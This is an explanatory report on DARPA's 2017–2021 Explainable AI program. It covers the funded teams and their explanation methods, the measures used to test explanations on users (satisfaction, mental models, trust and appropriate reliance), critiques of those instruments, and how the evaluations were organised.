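# User evaluations in DARPA's Explainable AI program and their results

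## What was DARPA's Explainable AI program, and what did it set out to test?

The Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) program ran from 2017 to 2021 under the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US Defense Department agency that funds outside research on new technology. DARPA paid eleven research groups to build AI systems that explain themselves and required them to test the explanations on people. An explanation here is information an AI system gives a user about why it produced an output or how it generally behaves.

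DARPA's 2016 call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, describes two users. One is an intelligence analyst who receives recommendations from a big-data algorithm and cannot tell why it picked those items and not others. The other is a test operator who is trying out a new autonomous system and has to decide how to use it on later missions. Gunning, the program's first manager, and Aha, a Navy researcher, changed the second example in their 2019 account, *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, to an operator who sends an autonomous vehicle along a route.

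*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016), a briefing for bidders, listed six questions a user might ask the machine. They included "Why did you do that?", which concerns a single past decision, and "When do you fail?", which concerns behavior the user has not seen yet. An operator planning a mission needs to know when the system fails, and a good account of one past decision may not supply that.

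DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Frequently Asked Questions* (2016), its written answers to bidders, described the user as an expert in the subject matter but not in AI. The explanation only had to give this person an understandable rationale for the machine's decision, not persuade them of anything.

### Origins and organization

The problem was partly a result of AI's success. Early AI systems reasoned by logic over symbols that people could more or less read, and they could print their inference steps as a kind of explanation. But they were expensive to build and handled real-world complexity badly, and machine learning displaced them. A machine-learning system derives its own internal model from data, which usually works better, but the model isn't designed for people to read. The older systems' explanations had limits too. Gunning and Aha point out that a summary of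 a system's inner workings often fell short of what users needed to understand it.

According to XAITK, the website for the program's software toolkit, DARPA formulated the program in 2015. It published its call for proposals on August 10, 2016, and work began in May 2017. The eleven funded groups, which DARPA called performers, each had to supply a model that lends itself to explanation and an interface that delivers the explanation to a user. A twelfth team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC) with researchers from the firm MacroCognition and from Michigan Technological University, had to work out the psychology of explanation and advise the other teams on how to test explanations. The Naval Research Laboratory served as the government's independent evaluator.

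Gunning had told bidders to expect $800,000 to $2 million per team per year. At least one award was near the top of that range. The team led by Charles River Analytics had a four-year contract worth close to $8 million, according to the trade publication *Military Embedded Systems* (Daigle, 2017).

The call for proposals divided the work into 18 months of demonstrations, in which each team would choose its own test problems, and 30 months of comparative evaluations on common problems set by the evaluator. DARPA later loosened this plan. According to *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a slide presentation by Turek, the program's manager at the time, about 12,700 people had taken part in the user studies by July 2021.

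That emphasis on people sets the program apart. Gunning and Aha acknowledged that measuring explainability automatically would be convenient, but they ruled it out, reasoning that an explanation is effective only insofar as it helps someone. By contrast, Stumpf, Teso and Daly (2025) noted in *Explainability in Focus*, a report on a research seminar, that many studies of explainable AI still involve no human evaluation.

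### Two problem areas

DARPA asked for work in two areas, which correspond to the analyst and the operator.

In data analytics, an analyst uses a machine-learning system that has learned from human-labeled examples to classify new items, such as images or video clips. The analyst then has to reject false alarms, notice when the algorithm is out of date because the data have changed, and judge whether a recommended item supports or weakens a hypothesis. Several teams worked on a related task, visual question answering, in which an AI answers written questions about an image. For example, a user might show the system a street photograph and ask how many trucks are in it.

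For autonomy, the problem that concerns operators, DARPA wanted systems that used reinforcement learning. A reinforcement learning agent is an AI that learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, a number its designers attach to outcomes they like or dislike. It plays thousands of rounds of a game, or flies thousands of simulated missions, without being shown the right moves, and keeps whatever policy scores well. Real missions depart from the conditions the designers had in mind, so an operator can't be sure from a good test record how the agent will behave in the field.

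Three performer teams worked on both areas, three on autonomy only, and five on data analytics only. The table is based on Gunning and Aha's overview of what each team set out to build and the problems it chose first.

| Lead organization | Area | What the team set out to build | Early test problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| UC Berkeley | Both | Deep networks with added explanation networks | Driving, StarCraft II, visual question answering |
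| Charles River Analytics | Both | A causal model learned by experimenting on the AI | Atari games, StarCraft II, pedestrian detection |
| UCLA | Both | Graphs that break a scene or plan into parts | Household robot in virtual reality, driving game, video surveillance |
| Oregon State | Autonomy | Game-playing agents with explainable choice points | Real-time strategy games |
| Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) | Autonomy | A cognitive model layered over a learned one | Simulated drone flights |
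| Carnegie Mellon | Autonomy | New methods for explainable reinforcement learning | Simulated control tasks, service robots, educational software |
| SRI International | Analytics | Answers shown with the visual evidence for them | Visual question answering, questions about films |
| Raytheon BBN | Analytics | Networks whose units carry labels such as "wheel" | Visual question answering |
| UT Dallas | Analytics | Probabilistic logic models that users can correct | Activities in cooking and laboratory videos |
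| Texas A&M | Analytics | Simple models that imitate complex ones | Social media posts, news, images |
| Rutgers | Analytics | Training examples picked to teach the user | Images, text, film events |

Very little of the program's research was military. DARPA kept the whole program unclassified, barred classified data, and told bidders that their first test problems did not have to relate to defense. This made large user studies practical, but it also means that the evidence comes largely from games, street scenes and cooking videos, which matters to anyone who wants to base rules for weapons on it.

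### Three strategies and an assumed trade-off

The call for proposals sketched three ways to make a machine-learning system explainable, and left bidders free to mix them or propose something else.

Deep explanation modifies deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, so that the network learns features people can recognize or produces an explanation along with its answer. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a program update (Gunning, 2017), gives the example of a system that labels a picture a downy woodpecker and adds that the bird is black and white with a red spot on its crown. Researchers can train a second network to write such explanations, and DARPA noted that this could work without anyone identifying the features the first network had used. The explanation may therefore describe the bird accurately but mention features, such as the red spot, that played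 no part in the classification.

Interpretable models have no such gap, because the user can read the model itself. DARPA's examples included Bayesian rule lists, which researchers had already used to predict strokes. The method learns a short list of if-then rules from medical records, and a doctor can find the first rule that fits the patient and see the stroke risk it gives.

Model induction leaves the original system unchanged and treats it as a black box. The researcher changes the inputs, watches how the outputs change, and fits a simpler model to the pattern. For example, if a network classifies a photograph as a cat, the researcher can cover one patch of the photograph at a time and record how far the network's confidence drops. The patches that cause the largest drops mattered most. Charles River Analytics went further, adding and removing whole concepts to build a causal model of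 their effects. However, the simpler model is an approximation and can be wrong about the system in the unusual cases an operator worries about.

DARPA wanted all three because it assumed a trade-off between accuracy and explainability. Its call described an "inherent tension" between the two: the most accurate methods, such as deep learning, tend to be the least explainable, while decision trees (branching sequences of simple tests) are easy to follow but less accurate. Gunning showed bidders this trade-off on a chart with accuracy on one axis and explainability on the other, with deep learning at one end and decision trees at the other. The chart was labeled "notional," and the positions of its dots were not based on measurements.

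One result from the program runs against the assumption that making a system more explainable makes it less accurate. Turek reported on a Berkeley technique called guided zoom, which uses a method first developed for explanation to check whether an image classifier is relying on the same sort of evidence it relied on in training. If it isn't, the technique can change the classifier's answer. Accuracy rose from 82.3 to 85.0 percent on a set of bird pictures, from 86.9 to 88.3 on dogs and from 87.5 to 88.9 on aircraft. These modest gains show that work on explanation need not reduce accuracy and can sometimes improve it. The underlying system was still a deep network that no user could read, so the result leaves open whether a fully readable model can match an opaque one.

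### What users saw

Whatever the strategy, the user in an experiment met the result as something on a screen. The explanations came in a handful of forms.

A saliency map is an overlay marking the parts of an input that most affected the AI's output, often as a heat map with the influential regions in red. Text reasons are sentences like the one about the woodpecker. Explanation by example lets the user compare cases. After labeling a face angry, the Rutgers team's system would show the user some training faces it treated as similar and some it treated as different, and the user would work out what the angry ones had in common.

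Counterfactuals describe what would have happened if something had been different. The difference can be in the input (without the truck in the corner, the system would have answered "no") or in the action, as in UCLA's plan to predict the consequences of moves a robot had not made. Reward bars, which apply only to reinforcement learning, are bar charts of the reward the agent's model predicts for each available action, broken down by source. In a strategy game, one bar might show the predicted reward for damaging the enemy's base, and another, pointing down, the predicted penalty for damage to the agent's own. A user can then see that the agent attacked because the predicted reward was larger than the penalty.

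These forms of explanation support different kinds of understanding. In *Metrics for Explainable AI*, a paper from the IHMC-led psychology team, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) distinguish local understanding, of how a system made one decision, from global understanding, of how it works in general. Saliency maps and reward bars give local explanations. A user who wants to know when the system fails has to work out its general behavior from many of these, and how well people do that remains an open question.

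### The assumed chain from explanation to trust

The program's reasoning depends on the user having that general picture of how an AI system works, what it does well and where it fails, which psychologists call a mental model. According to Hoffman and colleagues, a good and satisfying explanation lets the user form a good mental model, which in turn improves task performance and produces appropriate trust. Task performance is how well the user and the AI together do the job the system is meant to support. Appropriate trust means that the user accepts the AI's output when it is right and rejects it when it is wrong.

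They introduced all this with the words "By hypothesis," and it should be read as a hypothesis. The diagram of the process showed where to take measurements. The same group later republished it in *Measures for explainable AI* (2023), where they called it "deficient" as a psychological model but kept the same measurements.

Each link is an empirical claim that could fail even if the others held. The analyst might find a heat map perfectly clear and still not know which images the algorithm will get wrong, in which case the explanation has not improved her mental model. Or she might learn where the algorithm is weak but do her job no better, because she would have caught those false alarms anyway or because reading the explanations used up the time she saved. Explanations could also lead her to trust the algorithm when she shouldn't, since a fluent reason for a wrong answer might make her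 more willing to accept it. DARPA allowed for such failures, writing in its call for proposals that it expected explanations to affect the user's performance "positively or negatively."

An explanation could also raise users' task performance without helping them understand the system. For example, a saliency map that highlights a truck in the corner of a photograph may help an analyst find the truck but teach her nothing about the algorithm. Her score would rise, yet she would be no better prepared for an image where the map highlights the wrong thing. The evaluators therefore needed to measure understanding, performance and trust separately.

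## How can one measure whether an explanation helped its user?

The program's first list of measures, in DARPA's 2016 briefing for bidders, had five headings: user satisfaction, mental model, task performance, trust and correctability.

Explanation satisfaction is the user's own rating of an explanation, and in 2016 it covered only clarity and usefulness. The mental model had five sub-measures. For example, the operator of a survey drone may understand an individual decision (it turned back yesterday because of the wind) or the overall model (it weighs battery charge against distance from home). She may also be able to assess the drone's strengths and weaknesses, predict what it will do on tomorrow's flight, or predict how she could intervene to change its behavior. A user can do some of these and not others, so a study that tests only one hasn't tested understanding in general.

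Under task performance, DARPA wanted to know whether the explanation improved the user's decisions. It also put "artificial decision tasks" here, meant to diagnose the user's understanding, which is a separate thing to measure. Guessing the drone's next move, for instance, tests the operator's mental model but isn't part of her job. The trust heading contained only the phrase "appropriate future use and trust." Correctability, which DARPA marked as "extra credit," covered whether the user could find and correct the AI's errors.

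Gunning and Aha's 2019 list left out correctability and added two measures that need no users. One is the AI's accuracy, compared with that of the best systems that don't give explanations. (The 2016 plan already called for the evaluator to measure this, but separately from the effects of explanations.) The other is explanation goodness, a judgment of the explanation against criteria fixed in advance. The 2019 list also renamed the trust heading "appropriate trust and reliance." Reliance is what the user does with the AI's output, as distinct from reported trust.

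| Measure | List | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|
| AI accuracy | 2019 | The AI's outputs on cases with known answers, and a non-explaining system's outputs on the same cases |
| Explanation goodness | 2019 | Judgments by researchers who did not build the system |
| Explanation satisfaction | Both | Users' ratings after they have worked with the explanations |
| Mental model | Both | Users' predictions or descriptions of the AI, and a record of what it actually does |
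| Task performance | Both | Users' final decisions, the correct answers and the time taken |
| Trust and reliance | Both (reliance from 2019) | Users' trust ratings and, for every case, whether the AI was right and whether the user accepted its output |
| Correctability | 2016 | The errors users found, and the AI's accuracy before and after their corrections |

Some of these data take much more effort to collect than others. A user can give a satisfaction rating in a minute, whether or not anyone knows the right answer. To measure appropriate reliance, researchers must know whether the AI was right in each case, which is easy to determine for photographs of trucks and much harder for an intelligence analyst's real material.

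### Where each measurement falls

The IHMC-led psychology team hypothesized a chain from explanation to appropriate trust that includes most of these measures. As Hoffman and colleagues describe it, initial instruction first gives the user a rough mental model of the task and the system. When the AI then gives a recommendation with an explanation, researchers can check the explanation for goodness, and users can rate how satisfying they find it. Next, a test of understanding measures the user's revised mental model, and a test of performance measures how well the user does the task with the AI.

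Trust has no test attached to it in the team's diagram, although it is on the 2019 list of measures.

The IHMC-led group later criticized a simplified form of this model, in which the user receives an explanation, understands it and performs better. *Evaluating machine-generated explanations* (2023) calls this "spoon feeding" because it leaves out the work users do when they compare cases and test guesses about how the AI works. A test given right after the first explanation could therefore miss understanding that takes several cases to develop. *Measures for explainable AI* mentions findings that people need fewer than ten cases to form a reasonable mental model and begin to trust an AI, which is encouraging for short experiments if it holds for harder systems.

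### The four experimental conditions

A score on any of these measures means little without something to compare it with. Gunning and Aha list four conditions for the program's experiments:

- **No explanation.** Users do the task with the explainable system, but without its explanations.
- **Full explanation.** The same system explains every recommendation, decision and action.
- **Partial explanation.** Researchers remove part of the explanation, for example the text reasons but not the heat map.
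- **Control.** Users work with a different AI, a state-of-the-art system that can't explain itself.

Comparing full explanation with no explanation isolates the effect of the explanations, since the AI is the same. The partial condition helps to show which part of the explanation is responsible. A user with a heat map may do better simply because she looks at the picture for longer, and the partial condition can also test for this. If a version without the informative part works equally well, the information did not cause the improvement.

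The control condition matters because a team may have given up some accuracy to make its AI explainable. In an invented example, users get 80 percent of cases right with the explainable system when it gives no explanations, 83 percent when it does, and 85 percent with the control system, which never gives explanations. A study without the control condition would report a gain of three points, even though users would have done better with the control system.

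### Rating the explanation

Hoffman and colleagues built separate but similar instruments for goodness and satisfaction. The Explanation Goodness Checklist has seven yes-or-no items on whether the explanation helps the reader understand how the system works, is satisfying, is detailed enough, is complete enough, helps the reader use the system, shows how accurate the system is, and shows how trustworthy it is. Researchers who did not create the system should fill in the checklist. Hoffman and colleagues drew the items from the research literature but report no test of whether independent judges using the checklist agree with one another.

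The Explanation Satisfaction Scale covers nearly the same topics, but users complete it after working with the system, rating each statement from 1 to 5. The 2018 version had eight statements, and the revised version in *Measures for explainable AI* has seven. The revised version omits the statement closest to the program's goal, that the explanation "lets me judge when I should trust and not trust" the system.

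The team validated this scale more than its other instruments, but only modestly. At a DARPA meeting, 35 people marked each of nine draft statements as essential, useful or unnecessary for measuring satisfaction. Most were researchers or computer scientists; three were psychologists and one was a test pilot. Many found a statement about irrelevant details confusing, so the team dropped it. Average agreement, on a scale from −1 to +1, ranged from 0.43 to 0.60 depending on the professional group. Some groups therefore fell short of 0.50, which Hoffman and colleagues cite as the critical value, even though counting "useful" as agreement made the test easier to pass. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently people answer the items on a scale, was high, at 0.86 out of a possible 1.

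The team also checked whether the scale separates good explanations from bad ones. Eight volunteers, all students and junior researchers at IHMC, rated explanations of cruise control, hurricane forecasts and phone directions. Good explanations averaged 42.75 points and deliberately bad ones 30.00. The difference is large, but with so few people it missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p < .08 rather than p < .05).

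The published numbers also have problems. The printed F value, .455, doesn't fit that p-value, but 4.55 would, so the decimal point is probably misplaced. And 42.75 is more than 40, the highest possible total for eight statements rated from 1 to 5, so the volunteers must have used some other form of the scale. The paper's conclusion that the scale is valid seems too strong.

A bigger study of the same kind would still not show whether satisfied users understand the system. According to one of the bad explanations, computers predict a hurricane's path by looking up the path that past storms from the same location took most often. This is wrong but easy to follow, and a reader who didn't know better could reasonably rate it highly. *Measures for explainable AI* warns that people may report being satisfied when their understanding is piecemeal or flawed.

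### Scoring the depth of an explanation

The satisfaction scale was not designed to distinguish a heat map from a tool that lets the user probe the system, so the IHMC-led team developed the Explanation Scorecard. It ranks explanations by how much they support the user's own efforts to make sense of the AI. (The similarly named Explanation Scoring System is a different instrument, which the government evaluator used to grade the design of user studies.) The table condenses the levels in *Evaluating machine-generated explanations*. Below Level 1 is a null level for systems that offer no explanatory material.

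| Level | What the user gets |
|---|---|
| 1. Surface features | What the AI looked at, for example as a heat map |
| 2. Successes | Examples the AI got right |
| 3. Failures | Examples the AI got wrong |
| 4. Reasoning | The rules or logic by which the AI decides |
| 5. Diagnosis of failures | Why the AI got those examples wrong |
| 6. Exploration | Counterfactuals, or tools for changing an input and watching the output |
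| 7. Interactive adaptation | A two-way exchange in which the user's feedback improves the system and the user's mental model improves too |

Early in the program, five of the eleven performer teams had systems whose explanations were exclusively at Level 1.

A system receives the highest level that any part of it reaches, even if it doesn't satisfy the levels below, which makes the score awkward to use as a grade. An operator who needs to know when a system fails would benefit most directly from Levels 3 and 5. But a system can reach Level 6 by offering counterfactuals without showing the user a failure, and so outrank a system that diagnoses its own mistakes.

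To validate the scorecard, three of the article's authors applied it to 34 systems described in 33 publications. Two of them initially agreed on only about half of the systems, and on 70 percent after discussion. A third rater then joined, the team revised the definitions, and agreement between pairs of raters rose to between 70 and 87 percent. A last discussion brought it to 100 percent. That final figure is not good evidence of reliability, because the raters had adjusted the definitions using the same systems they were scoring. New raters scoring new systems would be a better test. The exercise also had no users, so it didn't test whether people learn more from a Level 6 explanation than from a Level 1.

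### Finding out what the user understands

*Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review for the program, set a demanding standard for success. Users should be able to predict what the AI will do, including its mistakes, and explain why it makes those mistakes. They should also be able to explain to others how the AI works and judge when to rely on it.

Hoffman and colleagues list eleven methods for drawing out a person's mental model, which differ mostly in how much detail they provide and how quickly. Users can think aloud as they work or draw a diagram of how they believe the system operates. Both methods can reveal a lot, but transcripts take a long time to analyze and diagrams take time to draw. It is quicker to have users pick the closest match to their own view from several ready-made diagrams or explanations. However, people tend to overestimate how well they understand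 complex systems, and picking from a list does little to correct this. In a "glitch detector" task, researchers plant errors in an explanation and see whether users spot them. In cued retrospection, users answer questions just after finishing the task, such as whether they can imagine situations where the AI would make a bad decision.

To score users' free descriptions, the team suggests breaking an expert's explanation into its component claims and calculating what percentage of them the user's explanation also contains. Their example, a short expert account of cruise control, has ten concepts, seven relations and six complete claims. This method measures completeness well enough, but it weights every claim equally. A driver who knew everything about cruise control except that it doesn't apply the brakes on a downhill stretch would get a high score, even though that gap in her knowledge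 could cause an accident.

None of these methods came with a validated test for AI systems. Hoffman and colleagues cite studies in which different methods gave similar results, but also one in which people who drew better diagrams did not make better predictions. In another, people controlled a simulated industrial process well despite a limited or even incorrect understanding of it. Hoffman and colleagues therefore recommend more than one method, and suggest that 10 to 12 participants are enough for the slower ones.

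### Why prediction tasks can mislead

A prediction task tests a user's mental model of the AI by asking them to predict its next output, or whether it will be right. The task is quick and produces a number. Hoffman and colleagues recommend that users also rate their confidence and explain each prediction, and that researchers have a clear reason for the cases they choose.

The choice of cases matters because users can predict an AI's answers well without understanding it. If an AI is right in 70 of 100 cases, a user who always predicts that it will be right is correct 70 times. A user can also work out the correct answer herself and predict that the AI will give it. If the AI is asked to count the trucks in a photograph, she can count them and accurately predict a good system's output without knowing how it works. Only the cases in which the AI is wrong distinguish her from someone who understands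 the system. *Measures for explainable AI* describes it as an assumption that good prediction means a good mental model, and calls for research to confirm how such measures should be interpreted.

Predictions also become harder to score as the AI has more options. In *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems*, Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues (2024) tested 86 people on a 36-square version of tic-tac-toe in which four in a row wins. Participants saw between zero and three kinds of explanation, depending on their group. Each participant predicted the AI's next move four times. Ten named the right square on the first prediction, 3 on the second, 3 on the third and 80 on the fourth.

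When almost everyone fails or almost everyone succeeds, one group has little room to do better than another, and right-or-wrong scoring showed no significant differences between the groups. A participant who picked the AI's second-best move got the same zero as one who picked its thirteenth-best, so explanations could have helped people get closer to the right square without this appearing in the results. Right-or-wrong scoring is common in the field. One example Koujalgi and colleagues give is an earlier study by Anderson and colleagues of explanations for a game-playing agent.

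Their remedy is to give partial credit using the AI's own estimates. Many game-playing agents assign a value to every available move and choose the highest. "Loss in Value" is the value of the move the agent chose minus the value of the move the user predicted:

Loss in Value = V(agent's move) − V(predicted move)

In the tic-tac-toe study, a move's value was the agent's estimate of its chance of winning minus its chance of losing. In an invented example, the agent picks a square it values at 0.60. A user who predicted a square valued at 0.58 has a loss of 0.02, and one who predicted a square valued at −0.10 has a loss of 0.70. Both would get the same score if predictions were marked only right or wrong. A related measure, Loss in Rank, uses the move's position in the agent's order of preference instead of its value.

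Partial credit did not fully solve the problem. When Koujalgi and colleagues converted ranks into school-style grades, nearly everyone got high marks on the second and third predictions, where nearly everyone had failed before. This made the groups no easier to compare. Only the first prediction had a useful spread of scores, and it produced the study's only statistically significant difference.

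A later Oregon State study gave more encouraging results. *Loss in Value*, a 2025 workshop paper by Hamid, Dodge and colleagues, compared two versions of the explanations for a similar game. Each of the 69 participants made 17 predictions. Right-or-wrong scoring showed a difference between the versions on one prediction, while scoring by Loss in Value showed differences on six.

One version of the explanation listed the agent's top five options for its most recent move. In three of the six cases, the game continued much as before, so a move from the old list was usually a good prediction. In the other three, the game had changed course and the list was out of date, but participants kept choosing from it. The same explanation had helped in some situations and misled people in others, a difference that an average over the whole study could easily have hidden. This result calls for some caution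 because Hamid and colleagues describe the six differences as "visibly noticeable" in plots, which is a weaker standard than statistical significance.

Loss in Value only works if the AI assigns a value to each option and researchers can see those values. It also doesn't correct for users who predict the AI's choice by solving the problem themselves. It may even give them better scores, because a strong player who looks for good moves will usually pick one that a strong agent also values highly.

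### Trust, reliance and a worked example

Hoffman and colleagues recommend measuring task performance in familiar ways, such as counting the tasks that users complete successfully in a set time or the practice cases they need to reach a fixed standard. Trust is harder to measure, because the program's goal was for users to trust the AI when trust was warranted, and a trust questionnaire measures only how much they trust it.

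The team's trust scale has eight statements, which users rate from 1 to 5. They include "I am confident in the [tool]," "I am wary of the [tool]," and statements that the system is predictable, reliable and quick. Most of the statements come from an earlier scale for cruise control. Hoffman and colleagues relied mainly on the good record of such scales instead of validating the new combination. Later psychometric testing supported the scale once researchers removed one item.

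Researchers who treat a higher trust score as a better result are measuring the wrong thing, even if the scale is perfectly reliable. One trust-scale statement is "I can count on it to be correct all the time." A well-informed user should disagree with it if the AI is right 70 percent of the time. A single rating at the end of a session also can't show whether trust fell after the AI made a mistake, and Hoffman and colleagues advised the program to measure trust repeatedly.

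Trust may not be a single quantity. In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024) examined the most widely used trust questionnaire, which was one of the sources for the team's scale. They showed 1,485 people videos of chatbots and self-driving cars that worked well or badly. A model with two factors, trust and distrust, fitted the answers better than a model with one, though it still fitted poorly by one of the standard criteria. If the distinction is sound, an explanation could make users more wary of an AI's mistakes without lowering their overall trust in it, and a combined score would not separate the two effects. Scharowski and colleagues also point out that trust is an attitude and reliance is a behavior, so a study that records only what users do hasn't measured their trust.

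To find out whether reliance is appropriate, researchers have to split the cases by whether the AI was right. In an invented example, an AI is right in 70 of 100 cases. A user accepts or rejects each answer, first without explanations and then with them on an equivalent set of cases.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, user accepts | 56 | 66 |
| AI right, user rejects | 14 | 4 |
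| AI wrong, user accepts | 12 | 24 |
| AI wrong, user rejects | 18 | 6 |
| **Answers accepted** | **68** | **90** |
| **Appropriate decisions** | **74** | **72** |

Appropriate decisions are the right answers the user accepts plus the wrong answers she rejects. She made 74 without explanations (56 + 18) and 72 with them (66 + 6), so the explanations made her slightly worse at deciding when to accept. With them, she does barely better than if she accepted everything, which would give 70 appropriate decisions. A study that counted only acceptance would instead report a large improvement, from 68 to 90, and her trust ratings would probably rise as well.

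Her ability to tell right answers from wrong ones fell much more than one would guess from the totals. The explanations raised the share of right answers she accepted from 80 to 94 percent and the share of wrong answers she accepted from 40 to 80 percent, so the gap between the two shrank from 40 percentage points to 14.

A user can also be right to reject the AI's answer and still give a wrong final answer. If there are only two possible answers, rejecting the wrong one leaves the right one, but if there are more, she may choose another wrong one. Researchers therefore need to record her final answer as well as whether she accepted the AI's.

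The total of appropriate decisions treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, but in practice one is usually worse. Suppose accepting a wrong answer does three times as much harm as rejecting a right one. The user's mistakes then do 50 units of harm without explanations (14 + 3 × 12) and 76 with them (4 + 3 × 24), so the explanations increase the harm. If rejecting a right answer is three times as harmful instead, the explanations reduce the harm from 54 units to 36.

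The experiment can't determine which weighting is right, or how low the cost must be before a system is fit for use. *Measures for explainable AI* distinguishes measures from thresholds, which it attributes to policy. It gives the example of surgery, where a 90 percent success rate would be barely tolerable for a carpal tunnel specialist but miraculous for a spinal surgeon.

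## How were the evaluations run, and can the teams' results be compared?

DARPA's original plan would have made the teams' results comparable. In the program's second phase, all the teams in a problem area were to work on the same problems, set by the Naval Research Laboratory as the government's evaluator. Under DARPA's 2016 call for proposals, the evaluator would give every team the same training data or simulator and a description of the tasks users might have to do. Each team would train its model and connect it to its explanation interface, and users would then do the tasks with each system. The evaluator would measure each model's accuracy and the effect of the explanations. It would also test existing machine-learning methods with a basic interface, so that every team had the same baseline.

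The evaluator was also supposed to supply the participants, obtain the ethics approvals and analyze the data, so no team would have evaluated its own system. The problems would change and get harder, to keep teams from designing a system around one test. DARPA said it wanted to avoid "a unique, tailored problem for each research project."

The program dropped the common problems, and each team chose its own task, users and measures. In *DARPA's explainable AI (XAI) program*, a retrospective by the program's managers and evaluators, Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021) explain that they thought they would learn more from many approaches in many settings than from a contest on a few problems.

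In March 2019, DARPA still planned evaluations on "government-selected test problems" for fiscal 2020, according to its budget document *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019). The document put the program's fiscal 2020 budget at $26.05 million, up from $18.83 million, partly to pay for expanded testing. By that summer, Gunning and Aha were describing the second-phase problems as chosen by the developers and the evaluator, and the phase's name had changed from "Comparative Evaluations" to "Government Evaluations."

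### What the common problems would have made possible

In an invented example, one team reports that heat maps raised its users' accuracy from 60 to 70 percent, and another reports that example cases raised its users' accuracy from 95 to 97 percent. Readers can't tell from these results which kind of explanation works better, because the teams' tasks, users and AIs also differ. The heat maps produced the larger gain, but the second team's users had only five points left to gain. The example cases may have removed 40 percent of the remaining errors, while the heat maps removed 25 percent. Or the second task may have been so easy that the explanations hardly mattered.

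If the teams had worked on common problems, they would have shared a task and a pool of users, but each team would still have brought its own AI. Users of one system might then have answered more questions correctly only because its model was better. A fair comparison would have looked at how much each team's explanations improved users' scores over the same system without explanations, on the same task and with the same kind of people. Even this would have been imperfect, because a highly accurate AI leaves its users fewer errors to catch. But it would have come much closer to ranking the types of explanation than the program's separate studies can.

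### The three rounds and the participants

The program held three formal rounds of evaluation, one in the first phase and two in the second. The teams rehearsed in May 2018 by demonstrating early systems and presenting pilot studies, according to DARPA's web page on the program, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. The first formal round followed in the fall of 2018, and the teams reported their results at a program meeting that winter.

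For the first round, the Naval Research Laboratory wrote an evaluation framework with help from the IHMC-led psychology team, and the teams used it as a template. Each team picked a test problem in its area, trained an explainable model, measured the model's accuracy, added the explanation interface and ran an experiment with users. The framework gave the teams common categories of measurement, such as satisfaction and task performance, but two teams that both reported "task performance" could have measured quite different things. The other two rounds were scheduled at roughly yearly intervals.

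DARPA's call for proposals also outlined regular testing between the rounds: automated checks that developers could run at any time, online tests with paid workers perhaps once a month, and intensive yearly tests in which people would do more complex tasks. The online tests would use Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where people do small jobs for small payments.

Most participants in the program's evaluations were unsupervised, meaning that they worked through the experiment on their own, for example on Mechanical Turk. They made up about 10,800 of the roughly 12,700 participants Turek reported in July 2021, or about 85 percent. The other 1,900 or so were supervised by a researcher, who guided them through the experiment in person or over a video call. Unsupervised participants had nobody to check whether they read the explanations or to answer questions about the instructions.

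These labels describe how a session was run, not the participant's expertise, so either group could include students or radiologists. The total of 12,700 combines many studies of different questions and is not the sample size of any one finding. Turek's slides don't divide it by team, round or occupation.

According to the retrospective, a local institutional review board (a committee that checks research on people for risks and proper consent) first reviewed the ethics of each study plan. A Defense Department office that protects research participants then reviewed the plan and the board's findings. This process is standard for research on people that the department funds. It protects participants, but approval doesn't mean that a study can answer its research question.

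### How the evaluator graded the studies

The teams had no common problems to work on, so the evaluator, the Naval Research Laboratory, needed another way to hold them to a standard. It used the Explanation Scoring System to grade the design of each team's user study. According to the retrospective, the system covered the task, its domain, the explanations, the interface that presented them, the users, the hypothesis, the data collection and the analysis.

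The evaluators relied on expert opinion to decide what belonged on the scoresheet, and checked the items with a statistic called the content validity ratio. Each expert says whether an item is essential. If *n* of *N* experts say yes, then

Content validity ratio = (*n* − *N*/2) / (*N*/2)

The ratio is 1 if every expert calls the item essential, 0 if half do and −1 if none do. For example, if 8 out of 10 experts consider it essential to score the choice of users, the ratio for that item is (8 − 5)/5 = 0.6. A high ratio means that experts agree the item should be on the scoresheet. It doesn't show whether two graders would give the same study the same score, or whether high-scoring studies are more likely to get the same results when repeated.

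The Explanation Scoring System also didn't score the size of any effect. This was sensible, because a careful study that finds no benefit from explanations deserves as high a grade as one that finds a large benefit, and teams would have had a reason to hide failures if the grade had depended on success. But the scores can't replace the lost comparison, since a team could earn a high score for a well-designed study even if its explanations were useless.

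### What the teams tested

The table lists each team's tasks, its intended users and the explanations it planned to show. It is based on Gunning and Aha, with the Rutgers medical study added from Turek's slides. Teams could change their tasks in later rounds.

| Team | Test task for the AI | Kind of user named | Type of explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| UC Berkeley | Control a vehicle, play StarCraft II, answer questions about images | None | Explanations drawn from the model itself, and others chosen to fit the user's beliefs |
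| Charles River Analytics | Detect pedestrians, play the Atari game Amidar | None | A narrative of causes and effects, in an interactive display |
| UCLA | Interpret video from a camera network, carry out household tasks as a virtual robot | None | A dialogue about the parts of a scene, causes and alternatives, and the value of an action |
| Oregon State | Play a purpose-built real-time strategy game | Test pilots | Pictures and text about individual decisions, which the user can search through |
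| PARC | Fly a simulated drone | Drone operators and analysts | A map of the flight divided into segments, and tools for judging the drone's competence |
| Carnegie Mellon | Play Atari games, control simulated vehicles and service robots | None | Written descriptions of behavior, and the training data behind a choice |
| SRI International | Answer questions about images and films | None | Written reasons with the visual evidence |
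| Raytheon BBN | Answer questions about images | None | Statements, highlighted image regions, similar cases and reasons for rejecting other answers |
| UT Dallas | Recognize activities in cooking and laboratory videos | None | Several related explanations from a logic model that the user can correct |
| Texas A&M | Analyze social media posts, news and images | None | Heat maps and clusters of topics that show the predictive features |
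| Rutgers | Classify images and text; later, detect collapsed lungs in medical images | Radiologists, in the medical study | Training examples selected to teach the user |

Gunning and Aha name a particular kind of user for only two of the eleven teams and refer to "users" in general for the rest. Teams also don't necessarily test their systems on the people they designed them for. For example, a team could build an interface for test pilots but test it on whoever is available.

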